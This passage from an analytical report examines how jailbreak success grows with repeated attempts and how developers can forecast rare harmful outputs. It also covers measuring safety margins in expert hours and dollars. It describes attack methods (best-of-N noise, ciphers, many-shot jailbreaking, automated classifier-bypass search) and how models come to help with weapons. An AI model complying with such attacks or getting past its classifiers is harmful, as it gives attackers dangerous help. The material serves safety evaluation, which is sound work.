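Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both claims, arguing that there is no clean power law to begin with and that the switch to exponential growth can come from testing too few requests. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to break nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends on that request alone, and the chance that a single request stays unbroken always falls exponentially with more attempts. In the invented example above, the power law continues because there is always a harder group,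 but a test with 160 requests would run out of groups after seven or eight.

To test what causes the break in the curve, Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of a 400-request dataset. Each subset followed the same curve until its hardest request dominated the result, and the break came later for larger subsets. If a minimum success rate shared by all requests caused the break, adding requests should not keep delaying it.

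This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Biroli mostly attacked models by adding random noise to the numerical form of the request, and the theory excludes optimised attacks such as GCG. Halder and colleagues found the switch using an optimised attack. Their comparison with and without the added string doesn't rule out Biroli's explanation either, because a string that makes every request easier to break would also bring forward the point at which only the hardest request is left. Running the optimised attack on progressively larger sets of requests would help distinguish the explanations.

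### The barrier model

Biroli borrows a model from physics, in which a particle needs energy to escape from a trap. An attack has to get the language model over two barriers. One belongs to the request and represents the safety training's basic resistance to it. The other is random and depends on the particular alteration the attacker tries. Writing A for the first barrier and H for the second, the chance of a harmful response is

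p = e^(−A − H/T), capped at 1

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. At T = 1, a request with A = 2 breaks 5% of the time when the alteration gives H = 1 and 0.7% of the time when it gives H = 3.

Five parameters describe a model's resistance: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a number that sets how large H tends to be for each request, and the correlation between A and that number. Together they predict the result for any number of alterations, including when the attacker draws several responses to each.

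For each request, the barriers combine into an effective barrier E, equal to −ln of the average success rate per attempt. With N attempts, an attacker can expect to break requests with effective barriers up to about ln N. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises that limit only from 4.6 to 9.2. For Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, E averages 4.40, with a standard deviation of 1.76. A typical request would take about 80 attempts, and a request two standard deviations harder would take about 2,750.

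Because E roughly follows a bell curve, extremely hard requests are rarer than under the Beta model, and the unbroken share falls faster and faster, with no fixed exponent. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by about a fifth when the exponent is 0.1 and by 99% when it is 2. A power law fitted at one end of that range would therefore forecast the other end poorly.

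Biroli fitted the model to 100 alterations per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000. The predictions were off by an average factor of about 1.2 for two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A Beta fit to the same range of alterations was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller chat model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations, and the Beta fit was less accurate only where fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken. The choice of method may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether ASR will be 90% or 95%.

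The forecast also took more responses than the larger test. Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 per request, while the larger test used one response to each of 10,000 alterations. The result shows that the theory extends to many more alterations than the fit included, but not that a small test can replace a large one.

The main judge was also unreliable. When people checked a sample of the responses it had marked as harmful, they agreed with only 14%, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. When the analysis was repeated with the stricter judge, the barriers were higher and the forecasts were at least as accurate, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its level.

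### Forecasting rare behaviour

Best-of-N studies repeat attacks on a fixed list of requests. After release, a model also receives a vast number of different queries, and its developer may want to know how bad the worst will be. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use, which estimate how often a behaviour occurs, are less informative for rarer behaviours.

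In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this prediction from the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. As in the work on many-shot jailbreaking, these probabilities are informative even when the test contains no failures. The researchers convert the ten highest to scores, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are. They then extend the line to rarer queries.

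Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have about a 5% chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for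 a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of looking at the top ten.

Most of these tests measured only the probability of one specific harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled many responses to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

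Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got less encouraging results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and tried to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and they found no trend with model size.

They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance variation in the top few scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The second is that the true relationship may curve away from the line in either direction. The third is that real use may include a rare kind of query that the test happened to miss, which always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain no such attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment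 of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. If the test contains only ordinary prompts, extending a line through their scores cannot predict how the model will respond to the attacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures can be forecast accurately. In that experiment, the training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training, which barely changed the model, cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the real toxic prompts.

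*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of 7,725 queries, based on the other 30%. This is an easier test because the larger part was only a little over twice the size of the smaller. The set also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so a random split would put versions of nearly every question in both parts.

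### What doesn't carry over

All these methods assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from each refusal, and Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same population as the test queries. An attacker who breaks either assumption may do much better than the forecast. Even an accurate forecast for one attack doesn't predict how well it will work when combined with another. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

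The methods also do not predict the fitted values for the next model. Feng and colleagues warn that their values apply only to a particular attacker, model, judge and set of requests. Training can change such values greatly, even between models of the same size. Biroli measured an average effective barrier of 0.72 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 4.40 for the chat version made from it. These correspond to attack success rates of about 49% and 1.2% on a typical request. However, the noise was tuned separately for each model, so Biroli may have used different amounts on the two.

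The most promising regularity across models comes from Hughes and colleagues, who found that b was similar for many of them while a varied a good deal. If b also held for a new model, its developer would need only a short test to estimate a. With b at 0.28, an ASR@100 of 41% implies an ASR@10,000 of 78%, and an ASR@100 of 19% implies 63%. But the developer would still have to train the new model and attack it to know which forecast applied.

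## What gradual and abrupt change mean for safety margins

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether likely attackers have the resources to break it, and whether they will be able to break the next one. A forecast of the model's attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to make these judgments.

### Measuring a margin

Testers can measure an attacker's effort in attempts, hours of expert work or money. These vary so widely that a ratio is more convenient than a difference:

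margin = effort needed to break the system / effort that likely attackers can make

A margin above 1 means that attackers will probably run out of resources before they break the system. The margin depends on the attacker. If a system takes 40 expert hours to break, its margin is 2 against a group that can spend 20 hours and 0.02 against one that can spend 2,000.

Attackers can also choose their method, so the safety margin depends on whichever successful attack takes the least effort. Testing one attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the margin.

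### A forecast that goes wrong

In this invented example, experts use the strongest known attack on three successive models and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. The most likely attackers can spend 20 hours looking for one.

| Model | Hours needed, known attack | Hours needed, new attack | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
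| First | 10 | doesn't work | 0.5 |
| Second | 20 | doesn't work | 1 |
| Third | 40 | doesn't work | 2 |
| Fourth, as forecast | 80 | not considered | 4 |
| Fourth, as released | 80 | 5 | 0.25 |

The hours double each time, so the developer forecasts 80 hours for the fourth model. If each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the 95% range for that forecast runs from about 24 to 270 hours. Even the lower end gives a margin of 1.2. For a fifth model, the central estimate doubles to 160 hours, but the lower end rises only to about 28, so forecasting further ahead adds little assurance.

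But the fourth model can read a code that the earlier ones couldn't, and nobody has trained it to refuse requests in that code. An attacker needs only 5 hours to exploit this. The forecast for the known attack was exactly right, but the margin is a sixteenth of what the developer expected. The error bars didn't account for this new attack because they covered only measurement error in the known one.

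### Why the attack success rate isn't a margin

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't account for the attacker's resources, such as how many attempts they can make. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 49 attempts for a 50% chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Many people could make that many attempts, although the developer might notice and ban them first.

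The rate also depends on which attack the testers used. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under one attack that reused the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

Two models with similar attack success rates on single messages can differ when the attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems* gives single-message rates of 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4. With continued conversation, the rates were 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4.

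*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how broadly they apply and how easy they are to use, as well as how often they work.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak can make a model worse at the attacker's task, because the model may also have to decode a cipher or play a role. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In the May 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, the tax was much smaller for Opus 4.6 than for Haiku 4.5.

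The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five sets of harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. Decoding ability explains part of the trend, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. That ability can therefore both make an attack possible and make its results more useful.

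Harm can therefore grow while the attack success rate falls. Suppose 10% of jailbreak attempts succeed on an older model, which can do 30% of a set of dangerous tasks but loses a third of that ability when jailbroken. An attempt then produces useful help 2% of the time. On a newer model, only 4% of attempts succeed, but the model can do 80% of the tasks and loses 8% of that ability when jailbroken, so an attempt produces useful help 2.9% of the time. An attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak benefits even more, because the low success rate stops mattering once they have found it.

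Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance. Across the five models, they reduced it by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of agentic work, they reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. The study covered only one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks don't get past that company's current classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers. But the strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%, so Zhu and colleagues are right to advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when arguing that a model is safe.

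### Margins measured in hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how long experts take to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the later one, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours. AISI's list of publications showed no newer edition as of late October 2026.

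The increase is about fortyfold, but two systems can't establish a trend. If the figure kept rising fortyfold every six months, it would reach 280 hours and then 11,200, or about six years of full-time work, but safety plans shouldn't rely on that. AISI also found that progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and it was often much easier to get answers to requests unrelated to biology. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

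Expert hours may also become a poor measure of a safety margin once someone automates the work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets harmful requests past a model's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues ran it against the classifiers protecting three Claude models, and 92% to 100% of their harmful test requests got through. Using such a tool depends more on computing time and access to the model than on skill. A new attack can therefore shrink a model's safety margin even if the model hasn't changed.

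### Margins measured in money

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. These are the results from July 2026; the lower limit for the two strongest models comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

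| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 guided | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An estimate based on random search therefore overstates the safety margin against an expert, at least for these two models.

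The $14,000 estimate is a statistical lower bound, because finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 combinations is still compatible with about one in 330 being universal. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which would make attacks cheaper, and it leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

### Planning for gradual change

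If margins change gradually, developers can extrapolate them, and should base decisions on the lower end of the extrapolated range. They also need to forecast the attackers' side of the ratio. The capability-gap curve from Panfilov and colleagues implies that an unchanged model becomes easier to break as attacking models improve, and in Howe and colleagues' experiments, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation. Fitting a curve to results from repeated attack attempts can reduce the effort each measurement takes, but developers still have to measure the next model.

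A smooth trend can also speed up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Two new models then substantially exceeded both trends. These figures measure useful abilities rather than weaknesses, but attackers can use the same abilities. A regulator who bases a testing schedule on such a trend should therefore expect to revise it.

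### Watching for thresholds

When an attack depends on an ability, a developer can track that ability with harmless tests, such as whether each new model can read a given code or complete an instruction that takes several steps. Once a model begins to succeed, the developer should test the corresponding attack and repeat the test at each step up in capability. Testing during training also helps, because capability grows in smaller steps then than between finished models. The classifiers need the same checks, since they may not understand everything the model can.

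Fine-tuning may give an earlier warning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) studies tasks on which all current models do no better than chance. It finds that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that the amount of fine-tuning data determines how much weaker they can be. The paper fits an "emergence law" to this shift and uses it to predict when models will manage the task from only a few examples in a prompt.

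Suppose the largest current model has 10 billion parameters and can't read a certain cipher from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, models with at least 2 billion parameters can read it. With 1,000 examples the minimum is 4 billion, and with 100 it is 8 billion. If the minimum keeps doubling with each tenfold cut in examples, a model of about 16 billion parameters should need only ten examples, few enough for an attacker to put in a prompt. The developer could then add the cipher to its safety training before building a model of that size.

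For attacks, this kind of forecast would cover understanding but not compliance, and it works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

### Testing every release

If training affects vulnerability more than size does, one release's safety margin is weak evidence of the next one's. Timm and colleagues found that guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the attacks produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more, so a test limited to biology would have shown only the improvement.

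Smaller changes can also matter. Cisco found that switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a drop of 44.83 percentage points in the success rate of multi-message attacks. A test of the model under one setting may therefore not apply to a product that uses another, and users may not know which setting the product's developer chose.

Testing new models against old attacks is the easiest place to start. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Keeping a library of past attacks and running all of it on every release would catch failures like this, but not new kinds of attack.

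If training runs split into vulnerable and safe groups, much as Zhao and colleagues found that runs split on ordinary abilities, the same training method could produce a safe model in one run and a vulnerable one in the next. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its method produces a certain weakness in 30% of runs, and a 50% chance that it never does. One clean run, in which the weakness doesn't appear, would lower the probability that the method is flawed from 50% to 41%. Ten clean runs would lower it to under 3%, but few developers could afford to train a large model ten times. They could repeat just the safety training with several random seeds, which costs far less. Even then, a regulator should ask for tests of the exact model the company will release, instead of accepting results from an earlier run of the same method.

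### Retesting rules at one company

Anthropic, for example, has tried to turn such concerns into a schedule. Its original 2023 policy called for tests of dangerous abilities every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to give warning well before a dangerous ability appeared. In its record of later changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed tests. It also acknowledged that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, but considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

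Anthropic now gives more weight to the possibility of sudden change. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI, that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It promises to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it introduced.

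Requiring an analysis when capability rises makes sense if new abilities open up new attacks. It would be less useful if a change in training made a model easier to attack without making it much more capable. Franco's finding that persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 may be an example. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, so it might still catch and report such a change. But a rule based on safety margins would require a new analysis whenever robustness fell, even if capability had not risen.

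More frequent testing is becoming practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company's automated system could find jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The company could run such a system on every update, whereas a bug bounty takes months.

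Developers can also give defenders more time by delaying releases. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and malicious actors being able to use it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause lengthens the buffer only if attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. AISI estimated that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, and anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its safeguards.

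### Safeguards outside the model

A model's safety margin arguably doesn't have to depend on how its own vulnerability changes with scale. A developer can add classifiers, monitor accounts and fix jailbreaks as they appear, without retraining the model. If these safeguards are strong enough, it may not matter much whether the model itself becomes easier or harder to attack.

Some of the evidence on margins supports this. AISI attributes the progress in safeguards to extra layers of defence, faster fixes and better safety training. In data from a public contest, it found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and concluded that the developer's effort mattered most. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two companies that did best in their test. Both companies'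 models therefore withstood this set of attacks before and after a change of model.

But classifiers have weaknesses and thresholds of their own. A classifier may fail to decode a message that the model can decode, and one built for biological weapons may not catch other harmful requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also shows that attackers can target the classifiers directly.

When that happens, the model's own robustness matters again. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, regardless of which jailbreak produced them. If the model's own ASR rises from 10% to 60%, the share of attacks that get through rises from 0.5% to 3%, which the developer might accept. If a new attack gets past the classifier 95% of the time, the same rise in ASR takes that share from 9.5% to 57%. A developer that relies on classifiers should therefore also test the model without them, to learn how much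 protection would remain if they failed.
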